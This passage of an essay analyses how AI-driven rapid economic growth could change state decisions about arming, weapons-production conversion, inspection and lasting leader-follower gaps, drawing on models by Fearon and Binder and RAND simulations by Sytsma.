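| 5 | 5 | 6.6 | 16 |
| Yearly output after year 5 | 1 | 7.6 | 16 |

A state that will need its weapons at the end of the fifth year does best to build only factories until the fourth year. It ends up with more than three times as many weapons as it would have if it had armed from the start. The weapons are also newer, and it has 16 times the capacity to make more. China did something similar, much more slowly, in the 1980s, when its leaders put economic development ahead of the armed forces.

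Fast growth could thus discourage states from arming even after it had made arms affordable, because waiting would be so profitable. The patient state in the table builds no weapons for four years. Such restraint works best for states that are already hard to attack. A government with nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike can risk neglecting its other forces for a few years, but one with a hostile army on its border may not have that choice.

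How dangerous those years are depends on how fast the state could switch to making weapons. Suppose its rival arms from the start and never invests. If the patient state switched after one year, it would need another year to catch up, because the rival would keep building. If it switched after four years, it would need only about three months. It would also have to convert its factories, and Ukraine's largest drone makers took two to three years to reach full production. Robots that could change tasks by loading new software might make the conversion much faster.

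Factories that can switch quickly to weapons protect a state that delays arming, but they also give its rivals less warning. Suppose a country spent 3 per cent of its output on arms before its economy grew 32-fold. If it could then switch a tenth of its production to weapons, it would make as many in a week as it once made in two years. Other states would have little time to respond, and they would learn almost nothing about the danger by counting its existing weapons.

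Rapid growth could also raise the military burden. In Fearon's 2011 model, when an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's arms, each state wants three times the arms its rival could build before anyone reacted. If states could convert all their factories to weapons immediately, and it took a month to notice, each state would want a stockpile worth three months of output. A state whose economy does not grow can build this stockpile once and stop. If its economy doubled every year, it would have to keep adding to the stockpile, which would take about a fifth of output every year. That share would fall to about 5 per cent if inspectors could detect a switch within a week.

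Good inspection would therefore let states grow much faster, as well as making them safer. With a burden of a fifth, output grows 19-fold in five years, compared with 28-fold at the lower burden. Drexler proposed inspections to support a defensive buildup, but they would be just as useful to states that wanted to postpone arming.

The restraint also weakens as growth slows. If energy or land became scarce and output took ten years to double, a state would gain only about 7 per cent by delaying a purchase for a year. Rivals that had spent years building factories might then switch to producing weapons at about the same time, with far more capacity than before. Each would have a reason to start slightly earlier if it expected the other to switch.

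### When one state grows faster than another

If two rivals automate together and grow at the same rate, neither gains an advantage in production. But if one starts two years earlier and its economy doubles every year, Binder points out, it will produce four times as much as the other. A leader with an output of 400 could then spend 5 per cent of it on its military, and a follower with an output of 100 would have to spend 20 per cent to match it. A follower that feared conquest would have to spend that much, which would slow the growth it needed to catch up.

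Countries with the same technology could still grow at different rates if they reinvested different shares of their output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of the same size, one that reinvests everything and one that consumes half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. Consumption could then weaken a country's security even if its government bought no weapons, and Binder expects a geopolitical race to push reinvestment very high. Households would then be giving up consumption to build factories rather than weapons, but still largely for the sake of security.

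Governments that can ignore their citizens' wishes might do better in such a race. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to develop advanced AI but win the race to build industry. They also suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP might have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This does not follow if the larger economy has only built more copies of existing factories, because twice as many fighters of an old design may still lose to fighters of a better design.

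Binder argues that a state with few people but an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a populous state without one. It would need no arms workers and ever fewer soldiers. Starting size would still matter. If output doubled every year, a country with a tenth of its rival's output would need a head start of more than three years to catch up, and it would have to obtain the energy and minerals for that growth. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation could catch up with a lead of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

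The essay is more cautious about small countries. It suggests that a country would need to start with more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else, and that the United States could plausibly reach that share through its lead in AI. Such a country could become dominant without acting aggressively. Trade complicates this by spreading technology to the countries left behind.

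*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a second RAND study, examines when an early lead lasts. The model has two blocs that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they own. Better AI encourages wider use, and experience from wider use improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware. But technology also spreads to the follower, and hardware shortages hold back the leader.

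Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which one bloc had a head start of 3 to 24 months over the other. In 20 to 24 per cent of them, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded, the blocs moved back towards equality. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised this share from 46 to 62 per cent. With a gap that large, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's total income each year.

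These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not the probability of such an outcome. The most important range is for the parameter that determines whether a lead in AI technology grows or shrinks by itself. It was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so a lead reinforced itself in about 62 per cent of all draws, and in 96 per cent of those that reached a hundredfold gap. If AI technology spreads quickly between countries, extreme gaps should be far less common.

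The follower has much more influence if it acts early. Sytsma tested a package of measures to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its expansion, starting when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of cases where a technological lead reinforced itself, but in 93 per cent where the leader's advantage came from investment and experience. The model leaves out alliances and military conflict, but a government that expected economic measures to fail might consider attacking the leader's factories or data centres while it still could, much as Moltke wanted to fight Russia before Russia finished rearming.
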